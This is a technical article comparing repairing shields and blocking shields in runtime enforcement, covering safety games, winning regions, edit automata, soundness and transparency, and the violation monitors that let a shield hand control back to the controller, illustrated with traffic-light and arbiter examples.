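# Run-time monitors that repair unsafe outputs, compared with shields that block them

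## Background: controllers, safety automata and safety games

A shield is a small machine that engineers attach to a controller to keep a chosen safety specification true whatever the controller does. Shields belong to runtime enforcement, the part of formal methods that corrects a system while it operates, whereas ordinary verification tries to prove the system correct beforehand. Suppose a bug makes a traffic-light controller output green for two crossing roads. A blocking shield stops that output, or removes it from the options before the controller chooses, without picking a substitute to fit the situation. A repairing shield lets the controller choose and then, within the same time step, replaces the double green with a safe output such as red for both roads.

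The literature often uses the verb "block" more loosely. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses it for shields in general, and *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) describes a bus access as "blocked" although the shield had overwritten the signal that starts the access.

### Why attach an enforcer at all

A shield is unnecessary if the controller can be proved correct, but *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware designs where this is impractical. Model checking, which checks that every behaviour of a design satisfies a given property, may not finish on a complex design. It also needs the source code, which the buyer of a third-party component may not have. Reactive synthesis generates a correct design directly from a specification, but the specification must cover everything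 the design should do, and writing it can take as much work as building the design.

Könighofer and colleagues also consider systems that nobody can fully model at design time, because they keep adapting through machine learning or contain precompiled libraries. Even a verified system can encounter a hardware fault or an operator's mistake. Rodríguez and colleagues start from machine-learning models, whose unsafe behaviours keep them out of safety-critical systems.

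A shield is feasible even for a large controller because the properties that must never fail are usually few and short. The construction uses only the specification, so the resulting guarantee holds for any controller, including one that errs constantly. An engineer can therefore certify the shield, or the program that generated it, instead of the controller, and the certificate remains valid when the controller changes.

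The time needed to build a shield depends on the specification, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of states in the specification's automaton. Bloem and colleagues tested their tool on rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared bus. The tool took 0.1 seconds to build a repairing shield for a combination of three rules, whose automaton has 12 states, and 242 seconds for a combination of four rules, whose automaton has 18. Shields therefore become harder to justify as the list of critical properties grows. A specification that covered most of what the controller should do would lead to the same problems as reactive synthesis.

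### Controllers, traces and properties

In this theory, a controller is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and the input it has just read. It has finitely many states and starts in the state $q_0$. Its input letters come from an alphabet $\Sigma_I$ and its output letters from an alphabet $\Sigma_O$. Two functions fix its behaviour: $\delta$ gives the next state, and $\lambda$ gives the output. In each time step, a machine in state $q$ reads one input letter $x$, emits the output letter $\lambda(q, x)$ and moves to state $\delta(q, x)$. A letter is one combination of values for all the Boolean input or output signals, so two lamps that can each be red or green give four output letters. The papers on shields call this machine the "design".

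A trace is the finite or infinite sequence of input-output pairs $(x_0, y_0)(x_1, y_1)\ldots$ produced during a run. Each trace either satisfies a given property or violates it. Two kinds of property matter for shields.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. More precisely, once a finite trace violates the property, every continuation of that trace violates it too. For example, if both roads have had a green light at the same time, nothing the controller does later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. More precisely, every finite trace has some infinite continuation that satisfies the property. "Each road gets a green light infinitely often" is a liveness property, so an observer who has watched one road stay red for a year still cannot conclude that it has been violated.

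This asymmetry is why shields enforce safety properties. A shield should leave the controller alone until a violation becomes unavoidable, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that this never happens with a liveness property, so the shield would postpone its correction forever. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a finite trace can then violate it. In their case study, an unmanned aircraft has to reach a landing site within 10 time steps of a low-battery signal.

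Engineers write the safety properties as a specification automaton, $(Q, q_0, \Sigma, \delta, F)$. Like the controller, it has states and transitions, but it produces no output. In each time step, it reads the pair of input and output and takes the corresponding transition. The set $F \subseteq Q$ contains its safe states. A trace satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton stays in $F$ throughout the trace. If several critical properties each have their own automaton, the product of these automata is also a specification automaton. Each product state records the current state of every component and is safe when all of those states are safe.

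### The traffic light and the arbiter

Two examples from Könighofer and colleagues show what such an automaton contains and what it leaves out.

The first is a traffic light for two roads. Its outputs are rr, rg, gr and gg, where the first letter is the colour for the first road and the second letter is the colour for the second. A real controller might read car sensors and pedestrian buttons and run elaborate algorithms to keep traffic moving, but the specification has only two rules. The output gg must never occur, and the lights must not change from gr to rg, or back, without passing through rr. Three safe states are enough to express these rules: F, in which the first road has the green light, S, in which the second road has it, and N, in which neither has. Breaking either rule leads to a fourth state, the error state.

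| State | rr | gr | rg | gg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (first road green) | N | F | error | error |
| N (both roads red) | N | F | S | error |
| S (second road green) | N | error | S | error |

Each cell gives the next state. The automaton permits a controller that shows rr forever, which is safe but useless. This is acceptable in a list of critical properties, but it means the specification leaves out most of what makes the controller useful.

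The second example is an arbiter that hands out two resources. Its one input, r, is true when a client makes a request, and its two outputs, a1 and a2, grant resource 1 and resource 2. In state S2 of the specification automaton (unrelated to the S of the traffic light), the arbiter must respond to a request by immediately granting exactly one resource. Granting both or neither leads to the error state. If no request arrives in S2, every output is acceptable.

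The arbiter also has two liveness properties: it grants resource 1 infinitely often and resource 2 infinitely often. In linear temporal logic, these are written GF(a1) and GF(a2), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". The arbiter satisfies both as it stands, but the specification automaton includes neither, so a shield built from that automaton alone does not take them into account.

### The safety game

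If a shield acts only once the automaton has entered an unsafe state, it acts too late. Often even the step before is too late, as when a car has not yet hit the wall but can no longer brake in time. One can find the last moment at which a correction still helps by treating the specification automaton as the board of a two-player game.

In each step of the game, the environment picks an input letter, the system replies with an output letter, and the automaton moves to the state that the pair determines. The system wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state, and loses otherwise. The environment stands for everything outside the system's control, and the analysis assumes that it picks the worst inputs for the system.

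The winning region, $W$, is the set of states from which the system has some way of choosing outputs that keeps the play safe against every sequence of inputs. The standard way to compute it is to begin with all the safe states and throw out the hopeless ones until nothing changes:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{n+1} = \{\, q \in W_n \mid \forall \sigma_I \; \exists \sigma_O : \delta(q, \sigma_I, \sigma_O) \in W_n \,\}$$

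A pass keeps a state if, for every input, at least one output leads to a state that is still in the set. There are finitely many states, so the process stops, and the final set is $W$.

Both papers illustrate the point with the same automaton. It has one Boolean input, $i$, one Boolean output, $o$, and three states, of which only $r_x$ is unsafe. The automaton stays in $r_0$ if the output equals the input and moves to $r_1$ otherwise. From $r_1$, the input alone determines whether the next state is $r_x$.

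The calculation begins with $W_0 = \{r_0, r_1\}$. The first pass keeps $r_0$, because the system can remain there by choosing $o = i$, whatever $i$ is. It removes $r_1$, because one value of $i$ leads to $r_x$ under either value of $o$. This leaves $W_1 = \{r_0\}$. The second pass removes nothing, because choosing $o = i$ still keeps the system in $r_0$, so the winning region is $\{r_0\}$.

So $r_1$ is a safe state but a lost one. No violation has occurred when the automaton reaches $r_1$, and one may never occur, but that depends entirely on the inputs. Since a shield can change $o$ but not $i$, it has to act one step earlier, on the transition from $r_0$ to $r_1$.

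This calculation assumes that the system chooses its output after seeing the input, as a Mealy machine does. If it had to choose $o$ first, the environment could always pick the opposite value for $i$, so one more pass would remove $r_0$ as well and leave the winning region empty. In general, when the initial state lies outside $W$, the environment can force a violation whatever outputs the system chooses, so no controller or shield can enforce the specification.

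For the traffic light, the calculation ends immediately because the output rr leads from each of F, N and S to N. Every safe state therefore has a safe reply, and $W = \{F, N, S\}$. In this example, the last moment for a correction is the step in which the controller breaks a rule.

### Wrong outputs, and who replaces them

An output is wrong if it takes the specification automaton out of the winning region. Whether an output is wrong depends on the state. For example, gr is correct in F and N but wrong in S. It can also depend on the input. In the earlier version of the traffic light, Bloem and colleagues included a signal for an approaching emergency vehicle and required rr whenever the signal is on, so gr is wrong in every state while it is on.

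Whether an output is wrong under this definition depends on the worst inputs that could follow. In the small automaton, $o \neq i$ is a wrong output in $r_0$ even when the next input would have been harmless. A shield therefore sometimes corrects an output that would not have led to a violation. These corrections are needed to guarantee safety for all inputs, but there could be many of them where the real environment is much milder than the adversary in the game.

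Under a strict reading of the definition, a trace can also go wrong only once, because it counts as wrong from the moment it leaves the winning region. Recognising a second error requires an assumption about what the controller should have done at the first. Repairing shields use a separate automaton, the violation monitor, to keep track of this.

Blocking and repairing shields can both be built from the winning region $W$. While the automaton is in a state $q$ in $W$, every input $\sigma_I$ leaves at least one correct output, meaning a $\sigma_O$ for which $\delta(q, \sigma_I, \sigma_O)$ is also in $W$. The current state and input determine which outputs are correct, because the winner of a safety game never needs to remember how the play reached its current state. Könighofer and colleagues call their blocking shield preemptive. It stands before the controller (in their case a human operator)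 and offers it only the correct outputs. Their repairing shields stand after the controller and change its output only when that output is incorrect.

A preemptive shield lets the controller choose among the correct outputs, while a repairing shield must choose a replacement itself. Suppose the traffic light is in state F, where the correct outputs are gr and rr. A preemptive shield removes gg from the controller's options, and the controller uses its sensors and traffic algorithms to choose between gr and rr. A repairing shield acts after the controller has output gg, so it has to choose between gr and rr without information about the queues on either road. In state N, the same mistake leaves three candidates, rr, gr and rg, and the two safety rules provide no basis for choosing among them.

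## Blocking and editing: what each kind of intervention can promise

An enforcer can halt the system, cancel an output or replace it with a fixed default, narrow the system's options before it chooses, or rewrite its output. Each method can enforce a safety specification in the right setting, but they differ in which systems they suit and in what happens to the run after a mistake.

### Halting the run

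The classic theory of enforcement concerns monitors that can only stop a program. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that observe a program's steps one at a time and terminate the program when its next step would violate a security policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protection mechanisms work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the steps taken so far, not about what the program will do later or could have done in another run.

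This limits the policies that the monitor can enforce. A policy must judge each run on its own, because the monitor observes only one. If the policy forbids a finite run, it must also forbid every continuation of that run, since the program might stop there. A violation must also be detectable after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never act. Schneider showed that every policy meeting these requirements is a safety property. "No secret value influences a public one" does not qualify, because whether a value leaks depends on what the public value would have been in other runs. "No user waits forever for a resource" does not qualify either, because it is a liveness property.

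Schneider describes a safety policy with a security automaton. Suppose a program must not send messages once it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits every step, and reading a file takes it to a state that has no transition for sending a message. When the program's next step has no transition, the monitor stops the program before that step. Later papers call this a truncation automaton, because the result is a shortened version of the program's own run. A shield's specification automaton has an explicit error state where Schneider's automaton has no transition. It also separates inputs from outputs, because a shield can change only the outputs.

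Cutting a run short never breaks a safety property in this model, so a monitor that stops programs unnecessarily is still correct. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the original policy but stops runs that the original allows, and that the strictest policy permits no run. Halting monitors are also easy to combine, because a program running under several of them satisfies all their policies. Two repairing shields in a row don't guarantee this, because the second can change an output that the first has just made safe. Engineers therefore combine the specifications into one product automaton and build a single repairing shield from it.

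Schneider acknowledges that halting a program cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, if a user must receive a resource within ten seconds, halting the program does not prevent the deadline from passing. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, later corrected parts of the earlier account of what execution monitors can enforce.

The controllers that shields protect routinely face deadlines. The arbiter, for example, has to answer a request within the same time step. The devices around a synchronous controller read its output at every time step, even if the controller has stopped working. Bloem and colleagues therefore ruled out halting. Their shield must produce an output in every time step, without delay and without knowing what comes next, and it cannot add or remove time steps.

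Halting a synchronous controller amounts to sending a default output without having checked that it is safe. If a traffic light halts and its lamps freeze on their last colours, the two rules in the specification happen to hold, because gr may follow gr and rg may follow rg. In the version with the emergency vehicle, however, a frozen gr becomes a violation as soon as a vehicle approaches.

### Suppressing an output or sending a default

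Many programs act only occasionally, by sending a message or opening a file, and a monitor can suppress one such action while the program keeps running. *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues) gives the example of a server that accepts a request, sends an answer and logs the exchange. The specification forbids two answers in a row, but a bug sometimes makes the server answer twice. The paper's monitor lets the first answer through. If a second answer follows, the monitor suppresses it and every later action, so the server keeps running but its clients receive nothing more from it.

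Aceto and colleagues compared suppression with a technique that rewrites the system before deployment so that it cannot take the forbidden step. They proved that, for the safety properties they consider, the systems produced by both methods can perform exactly the same sequences of visible actions. The two systems therefore satisfy the same safety properties, but a sufficiently powerful observer could still tell them apart. After its first answer, the rewritten server can only log the exchange. The monitored server can still attempt a second answer, and once the monitor suppresses it, nothing the server does afterwards is visible, including the log entry.

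A synchronous controller has no equivalent of silence. Its output wires carry some combination of values in every time step, so suppressing an output means sending a different one, which an engineer has fixed in advance. A default $d$ is always safe if it keeps the specification automaton in the winning region $W$ (the states from which some choice of outputs can still prevent every violation) from every state and under every input:

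$$\forall q \in W \;\; \forall \sigma_I : \; \delta(q, \sigma_I, d) \in W$$

The definition of $W$ guarantees less than this. It requires only that each combination of state and input have a correct output, which may differ from one combination to the next.

The traffic light passes the test, because rr is correct in every state, even when an emergency vehicle approaches.

Granting nothing, probably the first default an engineer would try for the arbiter, breaks the specification in state S2 as soon as a request arrives. A default that always grants resource 1 would satisfy the rule in S2, but the engineer would then have decided in advance which resource to grant after every mistake, without knowing anything about the clients.

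Some specifications have no default. In the automaton with states $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_x$, the only correct output in $r_0$ is $o = i$, so any constant value of $o$ is wrong for one of the two inputs. A shield can easily enforce this specification, but only if it reads the input before it picks the output.

Where a safe default does exist, a circuit could satisfy the specification by sending it all the time. A traffic light wired permanently to rr obeys every rule. Bloem and colleagues reject this solution because the shield should change only wrong outputs and leave the controller's other work intact. For the ban on gg and the emergency rule taken alone, they give a shield that consists of two formulas:

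$$h' = \neg p \wedge h, \qquad f' = \neg p \wedge \neg h \wedge f$$

Here $h$ and $f$ are true when the controller gives a green light to the highway and the farm road, respectively, $p$ is true when an emergency vehicle approaches, and $h'$ and $f'$ are the corrected values of $h$ and $f$. The formulas leave every correct output unchanged. During an emergency, they set both lights to red (rr). Otherwise, they change gg to gr, which keeps the highway light green and turns the farm road light red.

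This choice can fail if the specification also forbids a direct change from rg to gr. If the farm road had the green light in the previous step, replacing gg with gr violates the specification. The shield must then keep track of its past outputs, and either fall back on rr or choose a replacement based on the state.

### Restricting the choice beforehand

A preemptive shield doesn't need to choose a replacement, because the controller cannot send a wrong output. Könighofer and colleagues built such shields for an operator who steers an unmanned aircraft by picking its next waypoint on a map. In each time step, the operator picks an action from the shield's list, the aircraft carries it out, and the shield updates its state based on the choice.

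As a Mealy machine, the preemptive shield has the same states and transitions as the specification automaton. Its output is a set of actions. If $A$ is the set of all actions, the shield in state $q$ under input $\sigma_I$ offers

$$\lambda(q, \sigma_I) = \{\, a \in A \mid \delta(q, \sigma_I, a) \in W \,\}$$

An action is on the list exactly when it leads to a state in the winning region. For the traffic light, the list contains gr and rr in state F, rg and rr in state S, and all outputs except gg in state N.

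The list is never empty, because the shield starts in $W$ and every state in $W$ has at least one correct output for each input. Whichever option the operator picks, the next state is also in $W$, so the next list isn't empty either.

The list also includes every action that can safely be allowed. Any other action leads out of $W$, where some sequence of inputs forces a violation whatever the operator does afterwards, so an enforcer that permitted it would lose its guarantee. Removing an action from the list would restrict the operator unnecessarily, because every listed action leaves a way to stay safe. Könighofer and colleagues therefore call the shield minimally interfering. Its minimality is relative to the specification and to the worst possible inputs.

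In one situation from their flight simulator, the aircraft is at waypoint 11, inside a restricted zone that it has to leave within two time steps. Another rule permits only moves along the connections on the map, so the operator can move to waypoint 3, 10 or 12, or stay at 11. Once the aircraft has spent two time steps in the zone, the shield also removes 11 and 12, because both lie inside it. The operator can still choose between 3 and 10 based on the mission. A shield with the default "stay where you are" would have broken the time limit at this point, although staying was safe earlier.

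The operator may want to know why an option has disappeared, so the shield's display shows a reason. To find it, the tool searches for a smallest set of rules that is enough on its own to exclude the action, and it must build shields for all subsets of the rules to do so. The longest synthesis time that Könighofer and colleagues report, which includes building these shields, is about 12.5 seconds, for a specification automaton with 100 states.

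The main limitation of a preemptive shield is that the controller has to accept a list of allowed actions. A person can do so, and so can a program that scores all its possible actions before choosing one, as many learned controllers do. A finished circuit computes a single output from its state and its input and has no input for such a list. A buyer without the source code cannot add that input.

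In exchange, the controller's record of events stays accurate, because the action it chose is the one that takes effect. Its next decision therefore starts from the true situation. If a shield suppresses or replaces an output afterwards, the controller may continue as though the original had gone out.

### Editing the run

In *Edit automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) extended the theory from monitors that recognise bad runs to monitors that transform them. An edit automaton reads a program's actions one at a time and can pass an action on, suppress it, insert other actions or terminate the program.

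*Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) gives the original definition of an edit automaton as a tuple $(Q, q_0, \delta, \gamma, \omega)$. $Q$ is the set of states and $q_0$ is the initial state. For the current action and state, the transition function $\delta$ gives the next state, and $\omega$ determines whether the automaton emits the action (+) or suppresses it (−). The insertion function $\gamma$ gives a sequence of actions to insert and the next state. For any action and state, at most one of $\delta$ and $\gamma$ is defined. If neither is, the automaton halts the program. A truncation automaton is therefore an edit automaton that only emits and halts.

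Ligatti and his co-authors use the running example of a market where customers take apples and pay for them. The policy requires that taking $n$ apples and paying for $n$ apples occur together, in either order. If a customer pays first, the automaton suppresses the payment and remembers it. When the customer takes the apples, the automaton emits both actions at once. If a customer takes apples and does something else before paying, the automaton issues a warning in place of the action of taking them.

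A policy that customers must pay for any apple they take is not a safety property. A run that ends after someone has taken an apple violates the policy, but the same run satisfies it if the next action is the payment. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce such a policy, because they would have to stop the customer at the first action. An edit automaton enforces it by withholding the first half of a transaction until the other half arrives.

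Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2009) later described the properties that edit automata can enforce in this way, apart from some technical conditions, as renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it. The automaton can withhold actions while the run so far violates the property and release them each time the run satisfies it again. All safety properties are renewal properties, since every beginning of a good run is good and a bad run has only finitely many good beginnings.

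Edit automata are more powerful than truncation automata only because they can withhold actions. Under a stricter standard called precise enforcement, the automaton has to emit each action of a valid run as soon as it arrives. Bielova and Massacci recall that edit automata then enforce no more properties than truncation automata do. A shield for a synchronous controller works under a similar constraint, since it cannot hold back an output until later outputs show whether it was harmless. Placing the shield after the controller therefore does not let it enforce more specifications. Preemptive and repairing shields can both enforce exactly those safety specifications whose initial state lies in the winning region.

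### Soundness and transparency

The literature on enforcement judges an enforcer by two conditions. Let $E(\sigma)$ be the run that leaves the enforcer when the system has produced the run $\sigma$, and let $\varphi$ be the specification. The enforcer is sound if its result always satisfies the specification:

$$\forall \sigma : \; E(\sigma) \models \varphi$$

It is transparent if it leaves good runs alone:

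$$\forall \sigma : \; \sigma \models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; E(\sigma) = \sigma$$

Taleb et al. (2023) define transparency more loosely, allowing the enforcer to replace a good run with an equivalent one. The looser definition is necessary for the market because its automaton emits the acquisition before the payment, even if the customer paid first.

If a shield can change only outputs, strict transparency can contradict soundness. Suppose the controller in the small automaton outputs $o \neq i$ in state $r_0$. The run still satisfies the specification, so a transparent enforcer must leave the output unchanged, even though the next input can then force a violation. Könighofer and colleagues avoid this conflict by weakening transparency, so that their shield must leave the controller's outputs unchanged only until one is wrong.

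Neither condition restricts what an enforcer does with a bad run, except that the result must satisfy the specification. Bielova and Massacci found this gap when trying to prove that the market automaton enforces the market policy. They wanted to use a theorem from the same paper, whose proof shows how to construct an edit automaton for any enforceable policy. The construction produced a different automaton from the published one. Both handled a legal purchase as expected, but their results differed on illegal runs.

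In one of these runs, a customer takes an apple without paying, browses, and then pays for two apples and takes them. The published automaton emits a warning and then the purchase of two apples. The constructed automaton emits nothing, because it only releases the longest acceptable beginning of a run, which here is empty. Based on the policy's English description, Bielova and Massacci had expected a third result: a warning, the browsing, and then the purchase. Although the customer followed the rules after the first apple, whether the purchase goes through depends on a choice that the theory leaves to whoever builds the automaton.

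The same gap allows an extreme enforcer at the traffic light, one that passes the controller's outputs through until the first wrong one, whether gg or a direct change between gr and rg, and shows rr from that step on. A single glitch would close the crossing permanently. This enforcer is sound, because rr is always safe. It is also transparent, because transparency only constrains good runs, and a run that breaks either rule is not a good run. An enforcer that replaces one output and then returns control to the controller is also sound and transparent. These two conditions therefore cannot distinguish the two enforcers, even though returning control after a repair is supposed to be the main advantage of a repairing shield.

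### Editing inputs as well as outputs

A stronger version of transparency closes part of this gap. *Runtime Enforcement of Reactive Systems using Synchronous Enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for enforcers that can edit both the inputs and the outputs of a synchronous program. In each time step, the enforcer first edits the input from the environment if necessary. The program computes its output from the resulting input, and the enforcer then edits that output if necessary. The enforcer may not halt the program, delay anything or change the number of time steps.

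Their transparency condition compares each new step with what the enforcer has already released. If $(x, y)$ is the next pair of input and output, then

$$E(\sigma) \cdot (x, y) \models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; E(\sigma \cdot (x, y)) = E(\sigma) \cdot (x, y)$$

The enforcer must accept the new pair whenever it safely continues the released run, even if the system has made mistakes before. This rules out the traffic light that stays red forever. After the enforcer replaces gg with rr, an output of gr is a safe continuation, so the enforcer must accept it.

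Editing inputs also makes more specifications enforceable. In state $r_1$ of the small automaton, an ordinary shield cannot prevent a violation because the input alone determines whether one follows. An enforcer that may also edit $i$ can substitute the harmless value, but this changes only what the program receives. If $i$ reports that a car has entered the crossing, the car is still there after the edit. The guarantee covers the edited sequence of inputs and outputs, so its usefulness depends on what the inputs mean.

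*Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) describes cases in which editing an input makes sense. If a driver's brake and cruise-control signals arrive together, an enforcer can forward the brake signal and cancel the cruise-control signal. If an attacker feeds false inputs to an unmanned aircraft, an enforcer can suppress them. These edits do not hide a fact about the world from the program, because the input is a command or may be false.

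Their main case is a heart pacemaker, which also shows how little a default can achieve. One rule requires a beat of the ventricle, natural or paced, within a fixed time after each event in the atrium. If the ventricle does not beat on its own in that time, withholding the pulse breaks this rule. Sending a pulse in every time step breaks another rule, which sets a minimum interval between two beats of the ventricle. The enforcer therefore has to read the heart's signals and add a pulse at the right moment.

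Even under the stronger transparency condition, the enforcer of Pinisetty and colleagues may pick any value that keeps the run safe when an edit is unavoidable. Suppose the traffic light is in state N, the controller outputs gg, and the enforcer replaces it with rg. The controller then outputs gr in every later step, which is safe behaviour for a controller that has not seen the replacement. But gr is not allowed after rg, so the enforcer has to edit again, choosing either rr or rg. If it picks rg, it faces the same choice in the next step, and it can go on picking rg forever.

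Each of these edits is necessary given the enforcer's earlier outputs, so the enforcer is sound and transparent even in the stronger sense. Yet after the controller makes a single mistake, the enforcer's output never agrees with the controller's again. If the enforcer had picked rr in reply to gg, the two would have agreed from the next step on. To prefer rr, an engineer needs a measure that counts the steps in which the two outputs differ.

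The table compares the interventions, with the repairing shield listed separately because, unlike a general edit automaton, it must act within the time step.

| Intervention | Access needed | Who chooses the output | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | The program's steps and the power to stop it | The program, until the monitor stops it | The released part of the run satisfies the safety property | The rest of the run is lost, and a synchronous controller cannot stop producing outputs |
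| Fixed default | The controller's inputs and outputs | The engineer, in advance, whenever the controller errs | The specification holds if the default is safe in every state under every input | The default ignores the situation, and some specifications have no safe default |
| Preemptive shield | The inputs, the chosen action and a controller that accepts a list | The controller, from the safe options | The specification holds, and every safe option stays available | Finished circuits and other closed controllers cannot use the list |
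| Edit automaton | The program's actions and the freedom to withhold them | The program in good runs, the automaton in bad ones | Soundness and transparency, for some properties beyond safety | Outputs may arrive late, and the treatment of bad runs is arbitrary |
| Repairing shield | The controller's inputs and outputs within the time step | The controller, except when the shield deviates | The specification holds, and nothing changes before the first wrong output | The shield must pick a replacement without knowing the controller's aims |
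| Enforcer of inputs and outputs | Both sides of the controller within the time step | The controller, except when an edit is necessary | The edited inputs and outputs satisfy the specification | The controller may act on inputs that differ from the real ones |

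## Violation and deviation monitors: how a shield knows when it may overwrite an output

A repairing shield is a Mealy machine $S$ that reads the controller's input and output in each time step and emits the output that reaches the world. Könighofer and colleagues define it by two duties. Let $D \circ S$ be the controller $D$ with the shield attached, $\varphi$ the specification, and $S(\sigma_I \| \sigma_O)$ the outputs that the shield emits for the inputs $\sigma_I$ and the controller's outputs $\sigma_O$. The combined system must satisfy the specification whatever the controller does:

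$$\forall D : \; D \circ S \models \varphi$$

The shield must also copy the controller's outputs as long as the trace is not wrong, meaning that no output has yet taken the specification automaton out of the winning region $W$:

$$\sigma_I \| \sigma_O \text{ is not wrong} \;\Rightarrow\; S(\sigma_I \| \sigma_O) = \sigma_O$$

Bloem and colleagues had earlier derived the second duty from a more general requirement, which uses two measures. The first, $d^{\sigma}$, compares the controller's outputs with the shield's. It is zero for identical sequences, stays the same when both sequences grow by the same letter, and increases when they grow by different letters. The other, $d^{L}$, measures how badly the controller's trace violates the specification, and it is zero for every trace that satisfies it. An optimal shield always emits a trace that satisfies the specification, and it also obeys

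$$d^{\sigma}(\sigma_O, S(\sigma_I \| \sigma_O)) \;\le\; d^{L}(L(\varphi), \sigma_I \| \sigma_O)$$

where $L(\varphi)$ is the set of traces that the specification allows. Small violations therefore justify only small deviations.

It follows that an optimal shield cannot deviate before a violation has become unavoidable. Suppose it deviated during a finite trace that still has a continuation satisfying the specification. Then $d^{\sigma}$ would be positive, and it would stay positive for the whole continuation because it never decreases as the trace grows. But $d^{L}$ is zero there, because the continuation satisfies the specification, so the inequality would fail.

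In the proof, a violation counts as avoidable if any good continuation exists, even one that depends on favorable inputs. In the small automaton with states $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_x$, this reading conflicts with soundness in the same way as strict transparency. Bloem and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the worst future inputs in their construction, and the word "wrong" in the 2017 definition makes this assumption explicit.

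Like soundness and transparency, the two duties allow the shield to produce any safe outputs after the controller's first wrong one. To return control to the controller, the shield needs a running record, which two small automata keep. The violation monitor records whether the controller has erred recently, and the deviation monitor records whether the shield's output differs from the controller's.

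### Why the shield has to guess

After a repair, the controller's outputs and the released outputs form two different histories, because the controller does not read the shield's output. A shield that evaluated the controller using the released history could flag the effects of its own repair as new errors. In the earlier example, where the enforcer replaces gg with rg, such a shield would flag every later gr as a new error.

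The violation monitor therefore follows the controller's own outputs. The first wrong output takes the specification automaton to a state from which it can no longer check later outputs, so the monitor needs a new starting point. To find one, Könighofer and colleagues treat the error as a transmission fault, as if the controller had computed a correct output and continued accordingly, but a wrong letter had arrived in its place. Since several letters may have been correct, the monitor tracks all the states they would have led to.

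Some shields need no such guesses. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes shields for physical systems, such as a car that must avoid a wall without exceeding limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. To enforce a limit on the $k$-th derivative of the car's position, the shield stores the last $k$ observed positions. It forbids an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. The observed positions already reflect any repair, so the shield has only one history to track. This standard of minimal interference restricts which actions the shield may forbid, but not how long its outputs may differ from the controller's after a repair.

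### Building the violation monitor

The construction begins with the winning region $W$ of the specification automaton, because the monitor must record an error as soon as the controller leaves $W$.

The next step is a subset construction, a standard technique that turns sets of states into single states of a new automaton. Each state of the violation monitor contains a set $u \subseteq W$ of specification states that the controller may be in. Initially, $u$ contains only the initial state. When the controller outputs $\sigma_O$ under input $\sigma_I$, one of two rules applies.

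If the output is correct in at least one state in $u$, the monitor keeps the successors of those states and drops the rest:

$$u' = \{\, \delta(q, \sigma_I, \sigma_O) \mid q \in u \,\} \cap W$$

If the output is wrong in every state in $u$, the monitor records an error. It then considers every output $\sigma_O'$ that the controller could have given instead, and keeps all the successors that lie in $W$:

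$$u' = \{\, \delta(q, \sigma_I, \sigma_O') \mid q \in u, \; \sigma_O' \in \Sigma_O \,\} \cap W$$

A state that the monitor enters through the error rule is a guess state. The two rules produce the following automaton for the traffic light. "Error" marks the transitions on which the monitor records a wrong output.

| Tracked states | rr | gr | rg | gg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {F} | {N} | {F} | {F, N}, error | {F, N}, error |
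| {N} | {N} | {F} | {S} | {F, N, S}, error |
| {S} | {N} | {N, S}, error | {S} | {N, S}, error |
| {F, N} | {N} | {F} | {S} | {F, N, S}, error |
| {N, S} | {N} | {F} | {S} | {F, N, S}, error |
| {F, N, S} | {N} | {F} | {S} | {F, N, S}, error |

Suppose the first road has the green light, so the monitor is in {F}, and the controller outputs gg. The correct output would have been either gr, which leads to F, or rr, which leads to N, so the monitor moves to {F, N}.

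The next output narrows the set. If it is rg, only N allows it, because the lights may not change directly from gr to rg. The intended output in the previous step must have been rr, and the controller is now in S. If the next output is gr, the monitor cannot determine which output was intended, but it doesn't need to, because both F and N allow gr and lead to F. Similarly, an output of rr leads to N from either state.

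If the controller outputs gg again, neither F nor N can explain it. The monitor records a second error and moves to {F, N, S}, the set of all states reachable from F or N by a correct output. Even then, a single correct output is enough to restore certainty. An rr, for example, leads to {N}. (The worked example in Könighofer and colleagues gives {F} at this point, but their own rule gives {N}.)

The traffic light is an easy case because its state depends only on the last correct output. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which uncertainty can last much longer. Two output signals must always match, and once on, they must stay on for three steps. The specification has three safe states, here called A, B and C. In A, both signals may stay off, or both may turn on, which leads to B. Both must be on in B, which leads to C, and in C,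 which leads back to A.

If the controller turns on only one signal in A, the intended output may have been either option, so the monitor tracks {A, B}. If both signals are then on in every step, the set cycles through {B, C}, {A, C} and {A, B}, and the monitor cannot determine the controller's position in its three-state cycle. Once both signals are off in {A, B} or {A, C}, only A is consistent with the output, so the uncertainty ends.

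### When a second error counts

The monitor records a further error only if no state in its set can explain the output. Bloem and colleagues call this "innocent until proved guilty". In the traffic light, an output of gg followed by rg counts as one error, because the intended first output may have been rr. If it was gr instead, the change to rg broke the rule against direct changes, and the monitor would miss this second error.

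Missing an error in this way does not endanger safety, since a separate automaton checks the shield's own output. It does make the shield's task harder, because each recorded error allows the shield to deviate, and a monitor that records fewer errors allows this less often. The shield must choose a repair that lets it follow the controller under every explanation the monitor has not ruled out.

An error can also reduce uncertainty. In the version of the traffic light with an emergency vehicle, rr is the only correct output while the vehicle's signal is on. If the controller outputs rg instead, the intended output must have been rr, so the monitor then tracks a single state, even if it was tracking several before the error.

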